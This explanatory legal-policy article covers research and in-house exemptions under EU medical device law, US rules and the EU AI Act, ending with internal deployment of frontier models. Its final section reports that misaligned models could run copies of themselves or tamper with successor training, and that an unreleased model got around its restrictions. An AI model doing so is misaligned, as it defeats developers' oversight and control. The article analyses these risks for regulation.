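| An equivalent CE-marked product appears | For a while, but the hospital should start to switch |

Routine use across a whole hospital does not end a home-made tool's EU exemption, which would surprise many people. The exemption is for devices used on real patients from the first day and does not depend on the tool being experimental. Drift in this system therefore mostly means that the tool leaves the organisation.

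MDCG draws quite a fine line between sharing a tool and sharing its results. A hospital that gives doctors at a second hospital a login has made the software available to another legal entity. But the first hospital may analyse samples from elsewhere, read the results itself and pass them on. By analogy, its staff could perhaps score the second hospital's patients and send back the scores. The patients would face much the same risk either way. The US court drew a similar line between selling a test kit and providing a laboratory service.

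Hospitals may also share written procedures for making or using a device, because MDCG does not consider a procedure a device. A second hospital could follow the procedure to build its own sepsis tool, but it would need its own quality system, justification and declaration. But for a short scoring formula, the procedure and the tool are almost the same, and MDCG does not discuss how to tell them apart.

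The exemption more clearly stops applying when a hospital spins the software off into a company. A company that sells software is not a health institution, because its main purpose is not to treat patients or promote public health. The software needs a CE mark before the company supplies it to anyone, including the hospital where it began. This is easy to overlook when the same three programmers still work in the same office. If the hospital has assigned the code to the company and now licenses it back, the hospital is a customer, and its old declaration describes a device it no longer makes.

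### The Commission's proposal of December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening these conditions as part of a wider simplification of the device rules. The changes in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) differ for medical devices and diagnostics.

| Condition | Medical devices | In vitro diagnostics |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer to another legal entity | Hospitals may transfer a device to another health institution if public health, patient safety or patient health justifies it | The same |
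| No equivalent on the market | Stays, but a hospital may keep its device for up to ten years after it learns of an equivalent | Dropped |
| Paperwork | Shorter technical file | Shorter, and laboratories accredited to ISO 15189 may declare their accreditation instead of compliance with the safety requirements |

The sepsis tool would normally be a medical device if it worked mostly from bedside measurements, but a version that relies on laboratory results may count as a diagnostic. Its makers would then no longer have to consider whether a CE-marked alternative exists.

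The ten-year period would start when the hospital becomes aware of an equivalent product. MDCG now expects the hospital to begin switching then but sets no deadline, so the proposal would add a generous one. It would also reward hospitals for not looking for equivalents, much as the American rules on research-use-only kits favour makers that never ask their customers what they do with the kits. It would be better to start the period when the equivalent went on sale, a date the EU's device database could supply.

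When one hospital transferred a device to another, both would have to keep track of it, and the receiving hospital would have to report incidents to the one that made it. If fifteen hospitals used the same sepsis tool, its makers would hear of problems from all fifteen. But the hospital that made the tool would have become a supplier without the checks that other suppliers face. The proposed article on medical devices does not require a regulator's approval, and it sets no limit on the number of recipients apart from the existing ban on industrial-scale production. It also does not expressly require the receiving hospital to test the tool on its own patients. A model can perform much worse in a new place, as Watrowski and colleagues' ovarian tumour model did.

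Medical and laboratory specialists mostly support the changes to Article 5(5). BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents 34 European medical societies, wants less paperwork for hospitals and a safe way for them to share devices. The laboratories' case rests partly on figures from UZ Leuven, a Belgian university hospital. According to BioMed Alliance's *essential role of in-house devices in the IVD Sector*, the hospital built a quarter of its 2,200 tests itself, but 98 per cent of its results come from CE-marked methods, which fits the claim that the home-made tests serve unusual needs. In 2020 the hospital found no CE-marked alternative for 71.9 per cent of its own tests. The laboratories say that they don't want to compete with commercial tests and that the ban on industrial scale would still stop anyone who did.

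MedTech Europe, the trade association of device and diagnostics companies, supports simpler rules for hospitals and does not oppose transfers. In *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026), the association asks legislators to restore the equivalence condition for diagnostics. It argues that a CE-marked test has gone through a full assessment and should be the default, and that companies will invest less in such tests if laboratories can ignore them. It also warns of a "two-tier" system and of commercial laboratories that might outsource the manufacture of their own tests to escape the rules. The companies would gain from a rule that makes hospitals buy their products, but the warning about commercial laboratories is plausible, given how laboratory-developed tests grew in the United States.

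The Leuven figures support both sides. If the 2020 proportion still holds, the equivalence condition requires the hospital to write and update about 395 justifications for tests that have no CE-marked alternative, which is a lot of work for little protection. But about 155 of its tests would have an alternative, and no other condition requires the hospital to explain why it doesn't use the reviewed product. Legislators could keep most of the benefit by adding a line to the public declaration where the laboratory names any CE-marked alternative and gives its reason for not using it, or writes "none known".

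BioMed Alliance also has doubts about the wider reform and warned in 2026 that parts of it could lower safety standards and reduce transparency.

The proposal is not yet law. National governments had not agreed a common position by June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), which did not list in-house devices among the points needing more work. Parliament was then aiming to vote in early 2027, but on 25 November Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that a vote would take place in December. Parliament's public health committee had adopted its position by 3 December, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported, and it largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's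 *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The existing Article 5(5) applies until Parliament and the governments agree on a final version.

The revised rules would also apply in Northern Ireland, under its post-Brexit arrangement with the EU. Great Britain still uses its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are older than Article 5(5). The UK government (2026) said in a memorandum on the proposal that Great Britain accepts CE-marked devices until June 2030. It consulted between February and April 2026 on accepting them indefinitely, and it plans its own new rules on what must happen before a device goes on sale.

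### Hospital-built prediction tools in the United States

An American hospital that writes its own sepsis software has no list like Article 5(5) to work through. Whether the software needs FDA review depends first on whether it is legally a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from that legal definition. To be excluded, software must support health professionals with recommendations based on medical information about the patient, and it must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. The professionals must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

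A simple sepsis checklist would probably qualify. If it gives one point each for fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure, a doctor can see at once why a patient scored three. A model that combines 80 measurements into a score of 0.71 would have trouble meeting the last condition, because the doctor can't reconstruct the score and has little choice but to trust it or ignore it. The exemption makes sense because it covers software whose answers the user can check, and the original case for device rules was that users usually can't.

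Even if the complex model is a device, the hospital can also argue that it has no duty to notify FDA before marketing. That duty applies to people who are about to put a device into commercial distribution, and a hospital that uses its own software on its own patients isn't selling it. FDA rejected this kind of reasoning for laboratory tests and lost in court in 2025, but the court relied on the fact that a laboratory test is a professional service. That reasoning fits the sepsis tool less well, because a pathologist performs a test and takes responsibility for the report, whereas the software sends its alert straight to a nurse. A court would have to decide the question only if FDA brought a case, and FDA is unlikely to hear of a tool that hospitals don't have to register.

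In practice, the hospital's own committees are the main check on an exempt tool. A European hospital must at least publish a declaration that the tool exists, but an American patient may have no way to find out about it.

### Silent trials

Under either system, a hospital can run a silent trial to learn how its tool performs before anyone relies on it. The software scores patients in real time, but the clinicians treating them can't see the scores. Afterwards the team compares the scores with what happened to the patients. The US National Cancer Institute insisted on the same design for Duke's lung cancer score.

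The European exemption fits well with running a model without showing its output to clinicians. MDCG considers a device to be in use when a hospital applies it to the care or diagnosis of a patient, so such a model is not yet in use in that sense. The hospital may still need ethics approval and a legal basis for processing the data.

A test on old records can't replace a silent trial, mainly because of timing. The archive may date a blood result to when the nurse took the sample, although the laboratory reported it two hours later. A model tested on the archive then receives the result two hours earlier than it could in real use. Old records also contain traces of doctors' suspicions, such as an urgent order for a blood culture, so a model can appear to predict sepsis when its output only reflects a doctor's existing concern.

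Suppose the hospital admits 20,000 patients a year and runs its tool silently for three months. Of the 5,000 patients admitted in that time, 150 develop sepsis. On old records the tool had caught 80 per cent of cases and raised a false alarm for 10 per cent of the other patients. In the silent trial it catches only 90 of the 150, or 60 per cent, and again raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of the others, or 485 patients. The team finds that for 50 of the 90, the alert came after a doctor had started antibiotics. So only 40 of the 575 alerts, about one in 14, would have been useful. The hospital might raise the threshold, rebuild the model or give up on it before nurses have had to answer any useless alerts.

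Checks for bias need more patients. If 15 of the 150 patients with sepsis belong to one ethnic group and the tool catches 9 of them, it appears to work as well for that group as for everyone else. But with so few cases, the true proportion it catches could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to more than four-fifths. At this rate the hospital would need two and a half years to see 150 cases in the group. Pooling results with other hospitals would be faster, and the hospitals could do this without sharing the software.

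Before a silent trial, the team has to decide what to do if the software flags a patient whom staff seem to have missed. If someone watches the scores live and phones the ward, the tool is affecting care and the trial is no longer silent. Usually the team should look at the scores only after the patients have gone home. If the team thinks it would be wrong to withhold an alert, it already trusts the tool enough to need the evidence the trial was meant to provide.

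A silent trial can't show whether nurses will act on the alerts or begin to ignore them, so the hospital still has to study the tool after it goes live. Accuracy is harder to measure by then, because if an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. A hospital that retrains its model can avoid part of this problem by running the new version silently beside the old one and comparing the two on the same patients before switching.

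## Writing a research exemption into AI law

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI in most fields, has two research exemptions that work differently from the in-house rules for hospitals. It exempts AI used only for science, and work on any other AI system until the developer supplies the system to someone or starts using it. A developer does not have to apply for either exemption or tell a regulator that it is relying on one.

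The exemptions matter most for systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, lists their developers' main duties, which include managing risks, controlling the quality of training data, making human oversight possible and assessing the system before release.

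### Finished research tools and unfinished products

Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains both exemptions. Paragraph 6 exempts AI systems and models, and their output, if they are developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, call this the scientific-use exemption. It suits a finished tool that may stay in use for years, such as a model that a university laboratory uses to analyse cancer images for its studies and never to diagnose anyone.

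Paragraph 8, the development-phase exemption, covers research, testing and development before a system is on the market or in service, whatever the motive. A company that plans to sell hiring software is exempt while it builds the software. The exemption ends when the company places the system on the market or puts it into service, which includes using the system itself for its intended purpose. How this applies to an AI company that uses its own model internally is disputed. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", so a developer can lose it before the system is on the market or in service.

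*Recital 25*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, gives freedom of science as a reason for the Act's research exemptions. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. According to this one, a developer must comply with the Act if its research leads to a system that it sells or puts into service. A system also does not become exempt just because a researcher uses it, so a commercial screening tool that a laboratory buys for a study stays under the Act.

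Both exemptions lift the whole Act, including its bans. For instance, the Act restricts AI that reads people's emotions at work or school, but a laboratory may still build such a system and try it on recordings of actors. It could not test the system on staff in an office, because approval for a real-world test does not override the bans.

The Act's definition of "intended purpose" is a weak point because it refers to the use the developer specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. FDA, by contrast, also looks at a maker's conduct when it judges a research-use-only label. Suppose a developer's documents describe a tool as a research prototype, but the developer uses it to rank job applicants. The developer could argue that it has not put the tool into service, because ranking applicants is not the purpose in the documents. A court might well reject this argument,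 but a clearer definition would have included what the developer does with the system.

### Tests on real people

The Act defines a real-world test as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Such a test does not count as putting the system into service, but only if the developer meets all the conditions for testing. A developer that ignores those conditions risks having put an unassessed system into service.

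Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems in the real world. The developer must write a plan covering the test's aims, methods, places, people and duration, and send it to the national market surveillance authority. It normally has to register the test in an EU database. The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months, but the developer can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority first. Any ethics review required by other laws still applies.

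If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. Duke's ethics board also treated FDA's silence as permission. The Act's version is safer because the developer submits the plan to a named authority and registers the test. But a risky test could still go ahead if a new, understaffed authority doesn't read the plan in time.

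Article 61, reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires participants to give informed consent. The developer must tell them how to ask for the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions to be reversed or disregarded, and give them a copy of the dated consent form. The right to request a reversal is unusual. Patients can leave a medical trial but cannot have a treatment undone, whereas a university can reconsider an application that software helped to reject.

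The alternative is a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which a developer builds and tests a system for a limited time, following a plan agreed with the authority that supervises the work. The idea was introduced in British financial regulation in 2016, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Developers join voluntarily. A sandbox can include real-world tests, and a company unsure how the Act applies to its product can ask the authority during the project.

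So far, developers have had few sandboxes to join. Marcelin cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had a working sandbox, five other member states were setting theirs up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), still only one of the 27 member states had a sandbox running in May 2026, when EU negotiators agreed to give them another year to set one up. Marcelin also warns that national authorities may have unequal resources and that developers might choose the least strict sandbox.

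### Four cases

| Case | Exempt as a scientific tool? | Exempt as development? | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university laboratory runs its own model on stored cancer images | Yes | Yes, until the model is finished | Follow other law, such as data protection |
| A university tries its own admissions tool on this year's applicants | No, because it also serves admissions | No | Meet the conditions for a real-world test, or the duties for a finished system |
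| A hospital pilots a diagnostic model that doctors can see | No, because it also serves patient care | No | The same, and comply with medical device law |
| A company sells a model that began as research | Only before the sale | Only before the sale | Meet the duties for a finished system |

A laboratory model is the simplest case until it is published, which may count as placing it on the market. Meszaros and colleagues note that a developer can place a system on the market free of charge. *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* (Bizzaro and Napolitano, 2025) instead describes placing a system on the market as making it available commercially, which would leave more room for a researcher who posts a model online. Article 2 also exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk. A cancer model offered to hospitals for diagnosis could fall under the Act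 even if it is free.

The admissions tool is a typical case of drift. A university's data scientists build a model that predicts which applicants will finish their degree, for a paper they want to publish. If the admissions office also uses the scores, research is no longer the model's sole purpose. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) lists education among the fields in which a developer can use the real-world testing route.

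Consent is difficult here because the university is asking people to join an experiment while it decides whether to admit them. Many will agree for fear that refusing will count against them. The university has to assess those who refuse by its usual procedure and convince them that they have lost nothing by refusing. It could avoid this by first running the model on applications from earlier years, where the decisions have been made and the students have graduated or dropped out. That is laboratory work, so the development-phase exemption should cover it, although data protection law still applies.

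The time limit is useful in this case because it stops a university from running a tool as a "pilot" for five admissions rounds, as it could under a rule that depended only on the tool's label. Universities usually admit students once a year, so a test of six months, or twelve with the extension, covers about one round. After that the university must either treat the tool as a finished high-risk system or stop using it.

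In the hospital pilot, doctors see the model's output and may act on it, so the scientific-use exemption does not apply and the real-world testing rules in Article 60 do. Until July 2026, a developer could use Article 60 only for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to extend Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices. The device rules on clinical investigations still apply, so a hospital may need to meet two sets of requirements for one pilot.

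A hospital that builds its own model might not need this route. AI in a medical device is high-risk only if the device must go through an outside assessment, and a device made under the in-house exemption does not. A hospital could therefore argue that its tool's exemption from device certification also exempts it from the high-risk duties in the AI Act. This would be a second case of stacked exemptions, like a laboratory test built from research-use-only parts.

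The status of silent trials is less clear. Under the guidance on in-house devices, software in a silent trial does not seem to be in use yet. Meszaros and colleagues think the AI Act may treat it differently, since the hospital is testing the software for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. If so, the hospital needs approval and each patient's consent, even though the scores affect no one. Meszaros and colleagues would still count the work as development if the equipment were in the hospital only for something unrelated to diagnosis, such as checking data transfer.

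Requiring consent could weaken the evidence from a silent trial. In the earlier sepsis example, the hospital needed three months to see 150 patients with sepsis, or 50 a month. If only 30 per cent of them were well enough to consent, or had a representative who could do so in time, the trial would include 15 patients a month and take ten months. It would also miss many of the sickest patients, whom the tool is meant to help. A hospital that expects this may skip the silent trial, so the law could discourage the safest way of testing the tool.

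Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a research model retroactively loses its exemption when a company later sells it. Recital 25 suggests that it does not, because it requires compliance when a system reaches the market and leaves the earlier research exempt. But the seller of a high-risk system must show that the training data met certain quality criteria. Bizzaro and Napolitano ask if a trained model must be checked all the way back to its origin, which they consider practically impossible. Such a check is hard if the researchers kept no records, and the company may then have to retrain the model on data it can document. Waiving the data requirements instead, because the product began in a university, would be a mistake, as the mislabelled data behind the Duke tests show.

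### When the duties begin

The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties. The EU postponed them because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's scope, including both research exemptions, and its original bans |
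| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those on real-world tests |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state needs a working sandbox |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed uses, such as education and hiring |
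| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The admissions tool therefore falls under the December 2027 date and the hospital's diagnostic model under the August 2028 date, as the National Law Review also sets out. The rules for testing high-risk systems already apply, but the provisions that define which systems are high-risk have been postponed. As a result, it is unclear whether a university that tests an admissions tool in the spring of 2027 must follow Article 60. If it must, it would need approval to test the tool, even though putting the tool into full use would not yet trigger any of the high-risk duties.

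The amendments also kept a grace period for older systems. A high-risk system that is lawfully on the market or in service before the relevant date stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The EU will go by the date of the first unit of a given type and model, so a company that sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies afterwards without meeting those rules.

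For the next year, a developer may gain by declaring its research finished. A hiring tool released a month before 2 December 2027 will avoid the full duties it would face if it were still a research project on that date. FDA's 2024 rule on laboratory-developed tests would have similarly rewarded laboratories for launching early and leaving old tests unchanged. The EU's rule gives developers a stronger reason not to improve an old model, because any significant design change ends the protection, while FDA would have ended it only for certain kinds of change.

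### How a firm could misuse "research"

Liane Colonna, a law scholar at Stockholm University, criticised the exemption in 2023, when the Act was still a draft. According to *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), Aalborg University's announcement of a seminar on her paper, she argued that the draft did not account for how research increasingly crosses disciplines and involves public and private bodies together. The paper's title raised the possibility of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that it falls under the most lenient rule available.

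The final text still leaves room for this. EU law has no common definition of "scientific research", as Meszaros and colleagues point out, and the Act does not define "real-world conditions" either. A company could present a commercial project as science for its first few years and put off the cost of complying. It may not be lying, because early developers often don't know whether their work will have a commercial use. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses an older legal term, "avoision", for conduct that defeats the purpose of a law without breaking it. It classifies the ways firms might do this under the AI Act, starting with the Act's scope.

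Meszaros and colleagues describe four hypothetical ways to get around the Act's rules on real-world testing. A Belgian company could collect data at home and hire an Indian company to test the model on patients in India. A developer could claim to be working in a simulation while feeding in live data. It could split a diagnostic product into three models and submit only the image-processing one for real-world testing, while the two that make the diagnosis learn from the results in the laboratory. Or it could put a silent device in a hospital room that records doctors and patients and sends everything to the laboratory. Meszaros and colleagues doubt that these methods would succeed legally, because the Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. That argument is weakest for the first method, since the tests in India would produce output about Indian patients. The split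 product seems the hardest to detect, because the authority would see a properly approved test.

The "sole purpose" requirement also causes trouble for honest researchers. A system is exempt only if it was both developed and put into service solely for science. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a hospital team that starts building a melanoma detector for patients, then decides to finish it purely as a research tool. It is unclear whether the tool qualifies, even though nobody relies on it for care. The University of Girona's *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation*, guidance for its own researchers, also says that both conditions must be met and that tools already on the market do not qualify.

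The first condition does very little for safety, and it is hard to prove because it depends on what people intended years earlier. If the EU dropped it and looked only at current use, the melanoma team would be exempt and no patient would be worse off. Companies that sell a system to hospitals would still have to comply because they have placed it on the market, even if one customer uses it only for studies. The second condition is much more useful, and it is easier to check because a system that affects patients or applicants leaves traces in their files.

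### The burden on real research

Other critics think the exemptions are already too narrow. Bizzaro and Napolitano, of the Bruno Kessler Foundation, an Italian research institute, argue that the exemptions rest on an outdated division between commercial and non-commercial research. Documentation and approvals can delay a project until its question is out of date. Small research centres suffer most because they often have no compliance staff. Bizzaro and Napolitano fear that researchers will choose safe topics over important ones, especially in medicine, where the Act adds to existing rules.

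They compare the Act with the EU's general data protection law, which also has special provisions for research. Those provisions were meant to make it easier to reuse personal data for science, but their safeguards have often become obstacles, particularly for smaller institutions. This is their strongest argument, because it draws on experience with an existing law. It also suggests that a broader exemption with many conditions might help researchers less than a narrow one with few.

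Publication is a particular worry in AI, where researchers commonly post their code and models alongside their papers. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) is a guide to the Act for researchers who may not realise it applies to them. The position paper *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* argues that the Act's duties could apply to AI researchers in many more cases than they know. If posting a model counts as placing it on the market, researchers who release their models to meet a conference's expectations could lose the exemption.

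Some public funders create a similar problem by requiring universities to work with companies or pass results on to industry, even when the research has no obvious application. Meszaros and colleagues also mention non-profit projects, such as models that predict disease outbreaks or help with disasters, whose makers want to give them to governments for free. If giving a model away counts as real use, these groups would face the same duties as a company, and commercial firms from outside Europe might take their place.

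The last example supports the Act as much as it counts against it. A government that moves ambulances according to a free flood model depends on it as much as it would on a paid one. If the model is wrong, the makers' good intentions don't help the people in the flooded area. The lack of profit is a good reason to give such groups money or help with the paperwork, but not to exempt a system that people rely on. The complaint about publication is stronger, because a published model may never affect anyone.

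Neither side has much evidence so far. Meszaros and colleagues state that their scenarios are hypothetical and that they analysed no data, and Bizzaro and Napolitano name no project that the Act has stopped. The high-risk duties have not begun, so there has been little for companies to avoid or for researchers to comply with. To find out which side is right, an authority could start recording, before December 2027, how many developers ask about the exemptions and what their systems do.

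### Research models and datasets in products

The 2026 amendments contain something close to a research-use-only label. A company that changes someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes responsible for it under the Act. The original developer normally has to hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. But the developer does not have to do any of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

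A research group can therefore publish a general image model with one line ruling out high-risk uses. If a company then turns the model into a tool for detecting tumours, it has to meet the Act's requirements without the researchers' help. This seems fair to the researchers, who did not choose the new use and can't stop it. It also improves on the American label for laboratory kits, because someone is clearly responsible for the final product. But the company may never learn about weaknesses that the researchers know of.

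The waiver is harder to justify when the researchers profit from the new use. Suppose the group licenses its model to the tumour company for a yearly fee but keeps the restriction on its website. The group knows about the new use and earns money from it, much as a kit maker does when it sells to a laboratory that only tests patients. Legislators could have denied the waiver to any developer that accepts payment for the high-risk use.

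Datasets raise the same problem in copyright law. EU law has two exceptions that let people copy protected works to analyse them by computer, as Chambers explains. One is for scientific research. The other also covers commercial use, but authors and publishers can opt out of it. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs and document their training data.

Suppose a university collects a million photographs under the research exception, including 100,000 whose owners have opted out of commercial use. It publishes the collection for research, and a company downloads it to train an image generator that it sells. The university may have acted lawfully at every step, but the company can't rely on the university's exception. It has to find and remove the 100,000 photographs, which may be impossible if the university did not record the opt-outs. Deleting the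 files after training does not remove what the model learned from them. In May 2026 the EU's Court of Justice was still considering how the exceptions apply to training language models, in *Like Company v Google Ireland*.

A university could prevent most of this by recording the owner's opt-out next to each photograph when it collects it. This is easy at the start and much harder later, because web pages change and disappear. Companies can see from a "research only" licence that they shouldn't use the collection, but the licence doesn't help a company that wants to comply, or an authority that later wants to know what went into a product.

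### Other ways to draw the line

Copyright law offers one alternative to the AI Act's approach. It has a generous rule for research and a stricter one for commercial use, so a project that changes its purpose moves from one rule to the other. Under the AI Act, a high-risk project goes from no duties to the full set, with only the testing rules in between. A developer has more to gain from continuing to call its work research when that jump is larger.

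An AI law could also borrow from American laboratory law, where the research exemption depends on whether a laboratory reports individual patients' results. It could exempt any system whose output nobody uses to make a decision about an identifiable person. This would exempt the laboratory model and the silent trial, but not the admissions tool or the hospital pilot, and the law would not need to define "scientific research". The AI Act already has a similar rule, which allows personal data to be processed in a sandbox only if the processing does not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned. WilmerHale describes this condition as particularly challenging.

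A test based on decisions about people would miss other kinds of harm, such as damage caused by an AI system that writes software or controls machinery. It would also be a poor fit for the most capable general models, whose main risks may arise before anyone outside the company uses them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of such models (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). A law that covers all kinds of AI would probably need both a test based on decisions about people and one that covers internal use.

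Wherever a law draws the line around research, someone has to be able to find the systems it exempts. The AI Act handles this better for a different exemption. A developer that decides its system is not high-risk, even though it belongs to one of the listed fields, such as education, must write down its reasons before release, register the system in the EU database, and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask. A developer that decides its system is research has to do none of this, although it too is judging its own case.

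The EU could extend that duty to research systems that process data about people currently awaiting a decision or receiving care. The developer would file a single page stating the system's name, where it runs, who can see its output and when the project ends. A laboratory working on stored images would file nothing. Bizzaro and Napolitano would have reason to worry that the form will become much longer, as safeguards for research data have. The amended Act reduces a similar burden for organisations that use high-risk AI by letting them refer to the data protection assessment they have already written. The EU could let research projects do the same.

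## Deciding when a developer's own use counts as deployment

OpenAI staff could use the language model GPT-4 for six months before its release. Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, cites this as an example of internal deployment, where a developer makes a model available only within its own organisation. The EU AI Act never mentions internal deployment, so it is unclear whether the Act's development-phase exemption would still cover a model used this way today.

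### What unreleased models do

Staff can use an unreleased model for ordinary office work, such as legal or personnel tasks, but its most important use is helping to build more AI. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve made Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI systems were now improving the next generation of AI across the industry, including at Anthropic.

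None of this involves a customer, but it is consequential use. Suppose engineers accept 50,000 AI-written changes to their company's software each month, and one in 5,000 contains a flaw that reviewers miss. After six months, the company has 60 hidden flaws in its products and training code. Testing the model just before release would not find them, because the flaws are already in other software.

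A model can also do harm directly. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, might run copies of itself inside a company without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a milder incident that has already happened. The company paused staff access to an unreleased model that had got around its restrictions, and restored access after adding safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI counted internal deployments among its highest-risk work, because they give capable models access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

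A company may also have a commercial reason never to release its best model. If the model speeds up research, keeping it from competitors could be worth more than selling it. A rule that takes effect at release would never apply to that model.

### Four routes into the EU AI Act

Pistillo found four phrases in Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, that could cover internal deployment.

| Phrase in the Act | Why it might cover internal use | Difficulty |
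|---|---|---|
| Providers "putting into service" AI systems | The definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union" | It is unclear when use counts as "in the Union" |
| Providers "placing on the market" AI systems | Supply can be free, and "commercial activity" may include a company's own business | This stretches the ordinary meaning of the words |
| "Deployers" located in the Union | A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority | A company with no European staff would escape |
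| Output "used in the Union" | A model abroad may produce research that staff in Europe use | It is unclear how much use is enough |

The argument from "own use" is the strongest because those words appear in the definition itself. The argument from "placing on the market" relies more on interpretation. Pistillo draws on the European Commission's general guide to product rules, which describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and on a 2023 regulation that includes use in a trader's own business. Pistillo concedes that this reading would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

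The other two routes depend on geography. If an American company gives its internal coding agent to engineers in a European office, it is using the system in the Union, regardless of where it built the system. If it keeps the agent in America and sends the results to the European office, the phrase about output may apply. A broad reading of that phrase would cover any internal model that wrote part of a product sold in Europe, which is probably more than legislators intended.

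Winning this argument would achieve little by itself, because a coding agent is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses and putting one into service would trigger few duties. Ranking job applicants with the same model would be different, because hiring is on the list. The duties that matter here fall on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, includes a model's ability to automate AI research among the sources of such risk.

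### Three objections

The Act covers systems that a provider puts into service, but it covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Its definition of these models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before that point. An AI company could therefore argue that the important duties begin at release.

Pistillo answers that staff usually use a model inside a system that gives it tools, permissions and an interface. Recital 97 of the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Otherwise, Pistillo argues, the Act would cover a company's weaker, specialised internal tools and leave out its most powerful ones.

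This is a good answer, though it relies on a recital, which is not binding. Recital 97 also has a sentence that helps the companies, and Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote. Under it, the duties on models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses a model to summarise its own meetings would be exempt. A company whose model writes its products, or trains the successor it plans to sell, would struggle to argue that this work is inessential. The difficult case is a company that uses each model to build a better one and sells none of them.

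A second objection is that a company could call its automated AI researcher a scientific instrument and claim the exemption in Article 2(6) for AI built and used only for scientific research. Pistillo replies that the Act distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research without defining either, and looks for a definition in the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, the Act would exempt a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault, but not a system that finds ways to train the company's next model more efficiently.

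The analogy has limits, as Pistillo accepts. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and a theoretical idea about learning can end up in every later model. The EU's data protection law also supports the opposite view, since one of its recitals counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific research. But a company would still have to show that science was the system's only purpose, which is hard for a general model that also writes code for products.

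The remaining objection is that Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a system enters service. Pistillo points out that this article concerns work that people do on a system, whereas Article 2(6) concerns work that a system does. When staff start using model A to build model B, A is in service and only B is still in development. A's status is less clear if the company keeps training it while staff use an earlier saved version (a checkpoint). Pistillo also leaves open whether the exemption covers every step of development, from planning experiments to the final rounds of training.

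On these readings, development is exempt until someone starts using the system, inside or outside the company. The Act applies from then on, and it covers a general-purpose model once the company has built it into a system that it uses. Tools made and used only for science stay exempt.

### Where the question stands

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's memorandum, called the question open. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models come closest to an official answer. Their examples of placing a model on the market include one "used for internal processes", which supports Pistillo's reading. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and they can't remove the exception in Recital 97.

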